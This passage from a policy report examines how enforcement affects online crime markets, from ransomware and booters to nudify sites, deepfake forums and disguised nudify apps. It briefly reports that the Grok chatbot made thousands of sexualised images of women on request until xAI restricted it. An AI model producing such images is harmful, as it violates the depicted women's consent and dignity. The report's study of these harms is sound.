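| 2024 | 63.8% |
| 2025 | 28.8% |

The drop in 2025 is suspiciously sudden. If gangs began to invent more victims, for example, the share who paid would appear to fall. The security company Proofpoint put the share of victims who pay at 54%, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Two other figures are closer to Chainalysis's. Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that 69% of victims refused to pay, and a payment rate below 21% among cases that the security firm GuidePoint negotiated in the third quarter of 2026.

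If the fall is real, police deserve some of the credit. When they searched LockBit's systems, they found that criminals often keep stolen data even after the victim pays, which removes much of the reason to pay. Chainalysis says that action against the big gangs has scattered the trade among smaller ones, many of which use badly designed software that experts can decrypt. It also credits victims for responding better to attacks, and regulators for discouraging payment.

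The harm from ransomware can grow even when total payments stay steady. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. Victims that refuse to pay still have to rebuild their systems. Governments may therefore have limited criminals' income from ransomware but not the damage to everyone else.

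### Marketplaces on Telegram

Many scammers find money launderers through "guarantee" marketplaces on Telegram, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. In May 2025, Telegram closed channels belonging to two of the largest Chinese-language marketplaces, Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee. Many of Huione's merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, another Telegram marketplace, which Huione partly owned. To move, they only had to join another channel and tell their customers.

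Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). They used nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. That volume makes a lasting collapse after the closures unlikely, though an annual total can't show whether trade dipped in the weeks that followed. The merchants' customers include the operators of scam compounds, who must move large sums every week.

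### Cutting off the money

Criminals can replace a domain for a few dollars, but may find it much harder to replace a bank. *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) examined websites that used spam to sell medicines and counterfeit software. To accept cards, each seller needed an account at a bank that belonged to a card network such as Visa. Owners of the copied brands could make a test purchase, see which bank received the money and complain to the network, which could press the bank to close the account. Few banks were willing to take such customers, so a seller who lost an account had few other banks to try.

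Booters once relied on PayPal, and their revenue dropped when PayPal closed accounts linked to them. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a booter that made more than $600,000 in two years. Only 11% of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. The others could have switched too, but buying cryptocurrency takes some effort, and they only wanted a cheap attack on someone in a game. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

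PayPal's action reduced its own influence over the market, because the booters that survived had learned to take cryptocurrency. Ransomware gangs already ask for cryptocurrency, so closing a PayPal account would not disrupt them. Cutting off payments is most useful against a trade that still depends on ordinary payment methods and casual customers. Some nudify services probably fit that description, though losing card payments wouldn't stop a site from giving images away.

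Suppliers are another chokepoint, alongside payment. Some booters are only shop-fronts that resell attacks from larger ones, and Vu and colleagues could see their automated orders arriving at the seized sites. Ten suppliers received 97% of these orders, so closing a few suppliers can disable many shop-fronts at once. After the December 2022 seizures, the number of users placing such orders fell by more than 90% within a week. But the effects of pressure from companies do not always last either. Vu and colleagues mention that a harassment forum recovered a few months after several technology firms tried to force it offline in late 2022.

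### Spoiling the goods

Police could make a market work badly instead of closing it. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this in an online experiment with 392 people. Participants traded for 20 rounds in groups of three sellers and four buyers.

In each round, a seller chose how many goods to make (up to two), their quality and their price. Sellers could lie, as they can on a criminal market, by advertising better goods than they had made or goods that didn't exist. A regular good cost 10 points to make and was worth 30 to the buyer. A "super" good cost 50 and was worth 150, and a second unit of either cost twice as much as the first. Buyers saw each seller's ratings before they chose. Afterwards, they learned what they had really bought and rated the seller from 1 to 5.

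Gallo and colleagues left some groups alone as a baseline. In a second set, each purchase had a 20% chance of never arriving, and the buyer didn't know that anyone had interfered. In a third set, each buyer's rating had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. A fourth set faced both. The table shows results from the last ten rounds.

| Measure | Failed deliveries | Both problems |
|---|---|---|
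| Market efficiency, compared with the baseline | −70% | −76% |
| Sellers' earnings, compared with the baseline | −63% | −57% |
| Goods sold, compared with the baseline | −18% | −18% |
| Largest seller's share of sales (41% in the baseline) | 59% | 56% |

False ratings alone had no effect on efficiency. Buyers tended to return to the seller they had last bought from, so they could rely on their own experience.

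Efficiency here means the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved, and it can fall much faster than sales. Suppose a regular good costs the seller 10 points to make and is worth 30 to the buyer, so the trade creates a gain of 20. With a 20% chance of loss, the good is worth 24 points to the buyer on average, and the gain falls by 30%, to 14. Buyers also lost confidence and bought less often.

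For a crime in which each delivery hurts someone, the number of deliveries matters more than efficiency. If buyers make 18% fewer purchases and a fifth of the remaining purchases fail, deliveries fall by about 34%, assuming sellers cheat as often as before. That is a useful reduction, about as large as the one from the booter seizures, and it showed no sign of wearing off in the experiment.

The largest seller gained because it could survive a failed delivery. A seller with one sale in a round had a 20% chance of losing everything it sold, compared with 4% for a seller with two. If one of the two deliveries failed, the seller could still earn a good rating from the other buyer. Small sellers who lost their only sale then had trouble finding customers. A market with one dominant seller is easier for police to watch and may be easier to disrupt, as Collier and colleagues suggested of the booter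 market, where one booter was left with about 60% of the market after 2018. But the dominant seller also becomes richer and more powerful.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes real markets resilient. No new sellers could enter, and dissatisfied buyers could stop buying but couldn't try another market. Real criminals would also look for the cause of the failures and might find a way around it. The participants were online workers who played for points and didn't risk prison.

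Police must also be able to intercept the goods or make them useless. Gallo and colleagues give the example of a bank that cancels stolen cards just after a criminal buys them. A nudify site sends its pictures directly from its server to the customer, so police can intercept little unless the site's host cooperates.

Gallo and colleagues end by asking whether the authorities should allow an illegal market to keep operating. They see no difficulty if closing it would reduce crime most. But police who degrade a market they could have closed may reduce total harm while implicitly letting offences continue. Banks can refund victims of stolen cards, but a woman whose picture still gets through has no such remedy and could reasonably ask why the police left the site open.

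## How should limited policing and punishment be spread?

Police can't keep every criminal site closed, so they have to choose which offenders to pursue, and lawmakers have to choose how severely to punish those who are caught. In the simplest theory, a government can make up for catching fewer offenders by giving them longer sentences. A 1% chance of ten years in prison and a 10% chance of one year both give an expected sentence of 1.2 months, but the first needs far fewer detectives. A government short of investigators might therefore announce very long sentences for AI misuse and impose them on a few people to deter the rest.

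### Arrest deters more than the sentence

Real offenders respond much more to the chance of arrest than to the length of the sentence. Nagin's *Deterrence* describes several studies of harsher punishment that found little or no benefit. Penalties in Florida rise sharply when an offender turns 18 and moves to the adult courts, but offending barely changes at that age. In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood thought they were more likely to be jailed for stealing a car, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.

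California's "three strikes" law deterred some people, with arrest rates about 20% lower among those who faced 25 years or more for their next serious crime, but the prison terms probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. By contrast, a randomised trial found that people who owed court fines often paid when threatened with imminent jail, even for a short stay. Punishment has to be unpleasant to deter people, but making a long sentence longer adds little deterrence.

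Part of the reason is that an arrest can make someone lose a job or his family's respect, whatever the court decides later. Many offenders also care less about the distant future than about the present, so the tenth year of a sentence matters much less to them than the first.

Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible before anyone has committed an offence. When German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but the effect on fraud was smaller. Online fraud has even less to do with patrols, so hiring more street officers would probably do little to reduce it.

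Offenders who are anonymous or abroad have little reason to fear arrest. In *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) studied booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Providers outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe, and customers assumed they were too unimportant to pursue. One wrote, "The FBI has no control over France". Of 45 arrests, 38 came in campaigns that had no significant effect on the number of attacks.

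If an offender has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a five-year sentence, his expected punishment is about two days in prison. Doubling the sentence makes it about four days. Keeping the sentence at five years but raising the chance to 1 in 100 makes it about 18 days. Police may be unable to raise the chance, though, if the offender's own government won't cooperate.

Anonymity can also make one attacker's aggression embolden others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models a defender who can't be sure who attacked. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, presumably because the defender is then more likely to blame that attacker for their attacks.

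### Leaving offenders something to lose

Giving every offence a very long sentence can encourage more serious crimes. As Stigler pointed out, a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence means grading penalties by harm, so that an offender has a reason to choose the lesser offence.

Suppose the maximum sentence for abusing someone with AI-made sexual images is ten years, and an offender has a 10% chance of conviction whichever act he commits. The table compares a flat law, which imposes the maximum sentence for every act, with a graded one. Expected punishment is the sentence multiplied by the chance of conviction.

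| Most serious act | Flat sentence | Expected punishment | Graded sentence | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | 10 years | 12 months | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| Sharing it | 10 years | 12 months | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| Extorting the victim | 10 years | 12 months | 10 years | 12 months |

Under the flat law, a man who has made an image of a colleague risks no extra punishment if he sends it around the office or demands money from her. Under the graded law, sharing the image adds 3 months to his expected punishment, and extortion adds 11.4 months.

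Even the graded law gives him no reason to hold back the image once he has made the demand and she refuses to pay, because he already faces the maximum sentence. Lawmakers could set seven years for the threat and keep ten for carrying it out, or shorten the sentence of an offender who deletes the images. Thomas (2015), in *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution*, studied offenders who can take precautions to make a worse harm less likely. The fine for the basic harm should stay below the maximum, even if that harm is severe, so that offenders have a reason to take those precautions.

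In practice, the chance of conviction differs between acts. Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, found that the case for punishing worse acts more severely depends on every kind of offender being equally likely to be caught. If police can choose how hard to pursue each act, the best sanctions are equal, because police can steer offenders towards lesser acts by investigating worse ones more intensively.

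But police don't fully control those chances, because they often depend on whether the victim reports the crime. A woman may never learn that an image exists. She will probably hear about one that is circulating at work, but if someone is blackmailing her with it, she may keep quiet for fear that he will publish it. Suppose the chance of conviction is 2% for making an image, 20% for sharing it and 10% for extortion. The flat law gives expected punishments of 2.4, 24 and 12 months, so the offender faces a lower expected punishment for blackmailing her than for sharing the image. Under the graded law, the figures are about 0.1, 7 and 12 months, so extortion again carries the highest expected punishment.

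The drawback of the graded law is that its lighter penalties do less to deter the lesser offences. Bond and Hagerty (2009) discuss this objection in *Preventing crime waves*, using the example of armed robbery. A lower penalty for robbery than for murder gives some robbers a reason not to kill, but it makes robbery more attractive to everyone else.

With AI-made images, the harm from extra images under a graded law could outweigh the benefit of less extortion, because making an image takes so little effort. Suppose 100 men make images under the flat law and 20 of them go on to extort their victims, while under the graded law 300 make images and 5 extort. If a case of extortion does ten times as much harm as an image that someone only makes, the total harm equals that of 280 such images under the flat law and 345 under the graded law. In this example, the graded law is better only if extortion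 is more than about 14 times as harmful.

Lawmakers can limit the volume of misuse by making a small penalty likely. A school can often find out which pupil misused AI to make a picture, and a quick suspension may deter classmates more than a remote possibility of prison.

### Tipping a group into compliance

The chance of punishment also depends on how many other people are offending. Kleiman (2005) explains in *When Brute Force Fails* how this can produce two stable levels of crime with the same police force, much as a drug market can settle at either of two sizes.

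Suppose police can punish 10 people a month, and anyone whose risk of punishment reaches 25% stops offending. If 100 people offend, each has a 10% risk, so they all continue. If the number somehow falls to 40, the risk reaches 25% and all 40 stop. Anyone who then starts again alone faces almost certain punishment.

Police could force the change by punishing 25 people a month until the offenders took notice, then return to 10 or fewer. This temporary effort would bring crime down to a low level that takes little enforcement to maintain.

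Police could also manage it without extra officers by dealing with one group at a time. They might announce that for now they will use all 10 punishments on 40 of the offenders, such as the users of a particular chat group. Those 40 face a 25% risk and stop. Police then turn to 40 of the remaining 60, and finally to the last 20, whose risk is 50%. If someone from the first group starts again, police have to pursue him first, or the others will stop believing the threat.

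Kleiman's example is a car park where 1,000 commuters park illegally and one warden can write 100 tickets a day. The fine is $30, so parking illegally costs $3 a day on average, while parking legally costs $10. If the warden always starts at the front, the first 100 cars are certain to get tickets. As their drivers stop parking illegally, the 100 daily tickets reach cars farther back, until everyone parks legally.

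A warning sign would speed this up. If 90% of the commuters believed it, the warden could ticket all the rest on the first day. But Kleiman advises against bluffing, because drivers who discover that a threat was empty are less likely to believe the next one, even from a different agency.

The case for graded penalties also depends on which of the two levels crime is at. In Bond and Hagerty's model, some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime always helps during a crime wave, when police are overstretched and people would otherwise commit severe crimes. When crime is already low, the same reduction often does more harm than good, because it leads people who would have committed no crime to commit moderate ones. The objection that lighter penalties attract more offenders is therefore weaker where an offence is already rampant.

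Tipping is most plausible in a closed group, such as the pupils of one school. New offenders can undo it if they can arrive freely. Suppose police have reduced offending to zero, but 50 people who have never heard of the crackdown start the next month. If police can punish only 10 of them, each faces a 20% risk, so they continue, and the next 50 lower the risk further. An online service can attract far more newcomers, and those who live outside the police's jurisdiction face no risk even when there are few of them.

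Police must also be able to find the remaining offenders. A parking warden can see every car, so when fewer people park illegally, each is more likely to get a ticket. But if police discover only 1% of the people who make images in private, each person's risk of discovery is 1% whether there are 100 of them or 10, and there is no tipping point. Pictures that pupils pass around a school are easier to trace.

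Real offenders also differ in how much risk they will accept, and many misjudge it. So their numbers would probably fall gradually, and a determined few would remain.

Concentrating enforcement can still help if a market depends on a few people, as the booter market depends on those who run the servers. The work is tedious, and a former server manager told Collier and colleagues that the FBI's 2018 seizures had made the risk no longer seem worth taking.

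### Why crackdowns fade

Kleiman's strategy works only if crime stays low after police move on, and crackdowns have a mixed record on this. Of 18 that researchers had studied by 1990, 15 deterred crime at first, but only two had long-term effects. Most of the longer crackdowns soon began to lose their effect, sometimes even though police kept up enforcement.

*Using Crackdowns Constructively* describes the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's view that a crackdown is a form of bluffing, in which people see more police than usual and overestimate their chance of arrest. The effect presumably fades as they learn the real odds. Some crackdowns displaced crime, and in others crime fell and then rebounded sharply.

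However, five of the 18 studies found that deterrence continued well after police had left, and in two of them it lasted longer than the crackdown. This supports rotating crackdowns between places, because police can leave before the effect wears off, use the time elsewhere, and return without warning.

Barnes, Williams and colleagues, in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, tested how long police can stay away from a crime hot spot. Each day for 248 days, they randomly chose which of 15 hot spots would get extra patrols. The lingering deterrence was greatest when police stayed away for four days after their last patrol. If that held elsewhere, one team could cover five places by spending a day in each in turn.

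Rotation conflicts with Kleiman's strategy. Kleiman would have police stay until a group has tipped, and tell offenders exactly what they will punish. Under rotation, police leave early and keep offenders uncertain. The better choice depends on whether a low level of offending can sustain itself. It might at a school where every pupil knows that the last three culprits were caught within a week. Where newcomers constantly arrive, rotation may be the best police can do, though offenders can also learn from repetition, as booter operators did.

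### Warning people before they start

Police can also try to reach newcomers before they offend. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people aged 16 to 24 in the UK searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The advertisements carried the agency's name, warned that such attacks are illegal, and linked to articles on gaming websites. An officer compared them to a police car driving past as a burglar sets out on his first job.

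Attacks on UK targets had been rising since mid-2016. During the campaign they almost stopped rising, and the slope of the trend fell from 2.9 to 0.1, while attacks on the United States and worldwide continued to increase. Collier and colleagues recorded where the victims were, but most attackers are probably in the same country, since online games usually match players with others nearby. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, less than any other measure they studied.

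One campaign without random assignment is limited evidence. Police also closed Webstresser, then the biggest booter, during those months, but the closure affected other countries too, so it doesn't easily explain why only the UK trend flattened.

Collier and colleagues think attacks levelled off instead of falling because existing customers no longer needed to search for a booter. But they also found that most customers buy a few attacks and soon leave. If the advertisements had stopped most newcomers, attacks should have fallen as the old customers left. The flat trend suggests that the campaign deterred only enough people to cancel the growth. New teenagers start playing online games every month, so police would probably have to keep advertising to maintain the benefit, but the advertisements are cheap enough for them to afford this.

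Warnings seem to influence other offenders too. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* cites a study by Blais and Bacher, who argued that a written reminder of the penalties for fraud changed how policyholders behaved. A former booter provider told Collier and colleagues about quitting after an email from US law enforcement, and thought many young people would treat such a message as a second chance.

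A search advertisement could reach a teenager looking for a nudify app in the same way, but it would miss anyone who found the app through a friend or a link on social media. Using advertising profiles to target young people is also controversial, partly because the agency adapted the approach from a counter-terrorism programme. A warning is unlikely to deter a professional fraudster, who already knows that fraud is illegal and has probably chosen a country where he doesn't expect to be arrested.

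## Have crackdowns reduced AI-made sexual images?

Crackdowns have closed several large deepfake sites and removed the most openly advertised nudify apps from app-store searches. But there is little sign that people are making fewer sexual images of others. Nobody can count the images directly, so researchers count forum posts, visits to nudify sites and apps in stores.

These counts probably miss many cases. Lakatos, who investigates the nudify business, cites a 2025 survey in Spain in which one in five young people said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude before they turned 18. By contrast, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a worldwide tally of about 600 affected students in nearly 90 schools. That tally presumably covers only the cases that became public.

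### How the trade works

A customer of a nudify website uploads a photograph, usually gets the first few pictures free, and then pays from about $1 each. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined 181 such websites. More than half the visits to the ten busiest came from people who went directly to the site's address. Search engines accounted for 25% of visits to those ten sites, links on other websites for 16%, social media for 4% and display advertisements for 3%.

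Many of those links come from promoters paid by the sites. One site claims to have paid its promoters over $2.6 million, at up to 40% of the revenue they brought in. If that is true, the promoters brought in at least $6.5 million.

Other people ask for images on public forums, where nobody has to pay. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, users post photographs of women and ask for nude versions. Other users, known on the forum as "wizards", make them to win admiration. Some run open-weight models on their own computers, so they don't need a nudify site or a card payment.

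ISD read such requests and found that many were for images of girlfriends, former girlfriends and relatives. Users had motives besides sexual gratification. One wanted images of a teacher to get her fired.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish a sexual image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a report, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

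The Act does not cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private. Some state laws do, but most target individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found only five that explicitly dealt with technology companies. In May 2026 Minnesota passed another such law, which bars anyone who controls a website or app from letting people use it to nudify pictures.

British law covers more of the trade. Sharing such an image, or threatening to, was already a crime. Since 6 February 2026, creating one of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, has also been a crime. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, criminalises the supply of nudify tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing reported images. But app stores still don't have most of the duties that the Online Safety Act places on social networks and search engines.

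Many nudify sites ignore the rules that already apply to them. Since July 2025, pornographic sites have had to check that British visitors are adults. On 1 April 2026, ISD could reach 163 of the 181 nudify sites it studied from Britain. Of those, two checked the visitor's age, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were 18, and 100 did nothing.

Prosecutors have mostly pursued site owners and people who publish images in bulk. In June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney obtained a $100,000 penalty against Briver LLC and a court order barring the company from running deepfake pornography sites. A year after the Take It Down Act became law, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with posting thousands of images (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*).

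In June 2026, federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of images and videos, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). French and Italian authorities helped, and the Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* credits a cybercrime treaty that lets countries preserve and share digital evidence quickly.

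Manhattan authorities seized twelve sites in September. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the district attorney's office believes the seizure was the largest of its kind, but the office had announced no charges. The same month, a court sentenced the first man convicted under the Take It Down Act to 15 years in prison. Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-made abuse images on his devices, and he had threatened victims with violence. Because his crimes went well beyond making AI images, a teenager with a nudify app would learn little from the sentence about their own risk of arrest.

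### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was the best-known site for sharing sexual deepfakes and had more than 650,000 users. It closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Its operators said a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently. Journalists had also been investigating the site, so the Act may not have been the cause. MrDeepfakes had opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a forum for deepfakes, and many of that forum's members moved there.

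In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025 to find out whether users moved again. The sites were 4chan and two large pornography forums, which they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors. They treated the House vote and the closure as a single event because the two came only a week apart.

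Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the synthetic control method to estimate how many deepfake posts each site would have had without the vote. Simply comparing posts before and after the vote would be misleading, since a growing site gets more posts of every kind. For each site, they calculated the weighted mix of sections for other kinds of pornography whose weekly posts best matched the deepfake section's before the vote. They then used this mix to predict the deepfake section's posts after the vote.

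Suppose that for months, the number of posts in the deepfake section had closely matched a weighted average of two other sections, with 60% of the weight on one and 40% on the other. If that average is 1,000 posts in a week after the event and the deepfake section gets 1,700, the event's estimated effect is 700 extra posts.

The table shows the results for the 23 weeks after the vote. The last column gives an approximate average for the whole study, for scale.

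| Section | Weekly posts above or below prediction | Average weekly posts |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1,500 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 900 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 (not significant) | 200 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 (not significant) | 500 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 10,000 |

The number of new contributors also rose above prediction, by 111 a week on site A and by 11 a week in site B's "AI-generated" section. Nobody could count new contributors on 4chan because its users are anonymous.

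Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether chance could explain the gaps by repeating the calculation for the other sections, as if the event had targeted each of them. On site A, the deepfake section departed from its prediction more than any of the other 26 usable sections, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. The 4chan request board also departed the most from its prediction, but the comparison included only ten boards, so this would happen by chance one time in ten.

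The 4chan figure includes every reply, so the increase in requests was smaller. Threads on the board averaged about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts would amount to roughly 280 extra threads. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a fake sexual image of someone, which suggests about 240 extra requests a week, many of them for pictures of private individuals such as classmates and coworkers. The site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so some of the later posts may have been requests that users had been waiting to make.

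Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event moved activity between sites without reducing it. Their data are stronger evidence that the event caused no lasting fall in activity on these three sites than that it caused the rise.

On site A, the growth began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the event back to that date, the average gap rose from 737 to 763 posts a week. If the vote had caused most of the growth, including the six earlier weeks should have lowered the average.

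Better AI tools could also explain part of the rise. A new model that made fakes easier or more realistic would increase posts in the deepfake sections and leave most other pornography unchanged. The estimate of the Act's effect would then include the new model's effect. Site B's results fit this explanation. Posts rose in its "AI-generated" section, which can include pictures of people who don't exist, but did not change significantly in the two sections more likely to show real people. But users may also have changed how they labelled their posts, perhaps to avoid attention.

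The study measures where people went, but not how much activity ended with MrDeepfakes, so it would miss a net fall if users posted less on their new sites. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week. If the two sites' posts are comparable, site A alone gained more than five times that many a week, which suggests that most of its growth came from somewhere other than MrDeepfakes.

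Closing MrDeepfakes may also have reduced viewing, which the study did not measure. A woman whose fake video disappeared with the site benefited even if its maker later posted videos of other women elsewhere.

The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove reported images and before any of the 2026 arrests and seizures. They show how users responded to a new law and a closure when those users had little reason to fear enforcement. Even strict enforcement of the 48-hour rule might change little on two of these sites. Site A has no procedure for removing images and appears to use hosting in Belize. Posts on 4chan often disappear within days, before a victim can find and report them.

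### Visits to nudify sites

Traffic to nudify sites held steady through 2025. Indicator, a publication that tracks the trade, found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. In those six months, MrDeepfakes closed, the Take It Down Act became law and San Francisco announced the closure of ten sites.

Clothoff, one of the most notorious nudify sites, had 1.98 million visits that October, more than twice its earlier monthly average. If Clothoff was among the ten, the other nine together probably lost visitors. Customers seem to have moved between sites while the total hardly changed.

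ISD's later figures are much higher, but they are not evidence of sudden growth. Its 181 sites had over 40 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, and the ten busiest received about 54 million visits a month. ISD included face-swap sites and general image editors that fail to block sexual images, and some of their visitors presumably weren't making sexual images. An analytics firm estimated the traffic, and the visitor total may count people more than once if they used several sites.

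### Apps that learned to hide

Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps and removed many from their stores in 2026. The results depend heavily on how researchers looked for the apps.

| Date in 2026 | What researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| January | Searched both stores for apps that undress women | 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store |
| March | Searched for common nudify terms | Numerous apps |
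| June | Repeated the March search | None |
| June | Tested 155 face-swap apps | 109 could make nude images |
| September | Checked a network of disguised apps | 27 on Google Play and 21 on the App Store |
| October | Searched from the accounts of fictional 13-year-olds | 135 apps they could download |

The Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group, ran the January search. It repeated the exercise in April for *Dangerous by Design* and found that the stores were running advertisements for nudify apps and suggesting further search terms. The apps it identified had earned more than $122 million, and 31 of them were rated suitable for minors.

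By June, ISD's search for terms such as "undress" returned nothing, but that result may overstate the crackdown's success. The same month, beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) relayed the results of the test of face-swap apps, which are marketed as a way to make friends laugh. A store can find the word "nudify" with a keyword search, but it has to test a face-swap app to learn whether it accepts pornography.

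The Tech Transparency Project used broader terms in October, such as "AI video generator". According to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), the Apple account could still download 24 of the apps with parental controls on, and the Google account 51, partly because the stores let developers choose their own age ratings.

In November, researchers at the non-profit AI Forensics exposed apps that hid their purpose from the app stores. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) describes one that offered to turn photographs of pets into portraits. When someone installed such an app, it contacted a server that decided which version to show. People who came from a Facebook or Instagram advertisement could get a menu of pornographic scenes to insert a photograph into, while a reviewer who installed the app directly from the store would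 see only the pet portraits.

*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, they found 444 linked apps, though not all were in the stores at once. Apple removed 19 of them after journalists supplied the web addresses involved. Apple said the developers had changed what the apps loaded after its reviewers approved them.

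People who search an app store for a nudify app won't find one that calls itself a pet portrait studio, so the network had to pay for advertising to reach customers. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 of the network's advertisements since January on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The crackdown on app stores therefore made the network more dependent on Meta.

Meta had banned the operator in 2025, yet the advertisements continued. After the November reports, Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets connected to the network. An advertiser that can open thousands of accounts can probably keep advertising after losing any one of them. If Meta verified who was paying for an advertisement before running it, the operator would find it much harder to return.

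### Many sites, few suppliers

Ding and colleagues compare current enforcement to whack-a-mole, in which one app or website disappears and another replaces it. They divide the technology behind these images into 11 kinds, including AI models, forums, search engines, app stores, hosts and payment processors. This makes it easier to see what a law doesn't cover. The Take It Down Act, for example, places duties on only one of the 11, the platforms where people share images.

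Enforcers have fewer businesses to deal with than the number of websites suggests. Cloudflare carried or protected the traffic of 104 of ISD's 181 sites, and Vercel hosted 28. In July 2025, Lakatos had found that 62 of 85 nudify sites used Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. ISD also looked closely at 28 of its sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that each seemed to have a common operator.

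If Cloudflare and Vercel dropped these customers on the same day, nearly three-quarters of the sites would have to find a new supplier. But most were built with standard software that is easy to move, so they could soon return unless other suppliers refused them too. When police seize one domain at a time, the owner has time to switch to others, whereas a joint refusal by the main suppliers would affect all of the owner's domains at once.

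MrDeepfakes shows how much damage one supplier can do to a site. Its operators said they had lost data and could not continue, whereas an owner whose domain is seized still has his files. A better-prepared site would keep a copy of its data elsewhere.

Payment companies have less control than the card logos on these sites suggest. ISD found that some sites passed card payments through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for a card network to see what the customer bought. One site recruited people to accept payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and forward the money. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general jointly asked payment firms and search engines to do more (Alaska Department of Law, *Attorney General Treg Taylor Joins Bipartisan Coalition*, 2025). In ISD's 2026 tests, simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo still led to nudify tools on the first page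 of results.

Crackdowns can also target sites that share AI models, but banned models can reappear on other sites. In April 2025, Civitai, one of the largest, banned models adapted to reproduce a real person's likeness. Users who had already downloaded these models uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site.

Grok is a more encouraging case. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs the women had posted. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok was producing more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour. On 9 January its developer, xAI, limited image generation on X to paying users, though anyone could still use Grok's separate website and app. xAI added further restrictions on 14 January.

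ISD counted about 428,000 requests to alter women's clothing or appearance between November and the end of March, most of them from late December to 11 January. The count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and by then Grok appeared to be refusing the requests. News coverage faded over the same period, so some users may have lost interest, and others may have moved to nudify sites. But xAI could stop Grok from making the images because the model ran on its own servers and users had no copy of it.

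### Images of children

The rule for AI-made images of child sexual abuse is simpler and stricter than the rule for images of adults. A child can't consent, so a platform that finds such an image doesn't need to check for consent. In Britain, even possessing one is a crime. The moral case for refusing to name an acceptable number of offences is also strongest for these images.

Platforms use hash matching to find known images of child abuse. After an analyst confirms that an image shows abuse, software converts it into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The platform calculates the hash of each new upload and compares it with a list of hashes of confirmed images, so it doesn't need to keep the images themselves. The best-known systems can recognise an image even if someone has resized it or slightly changed its colours.

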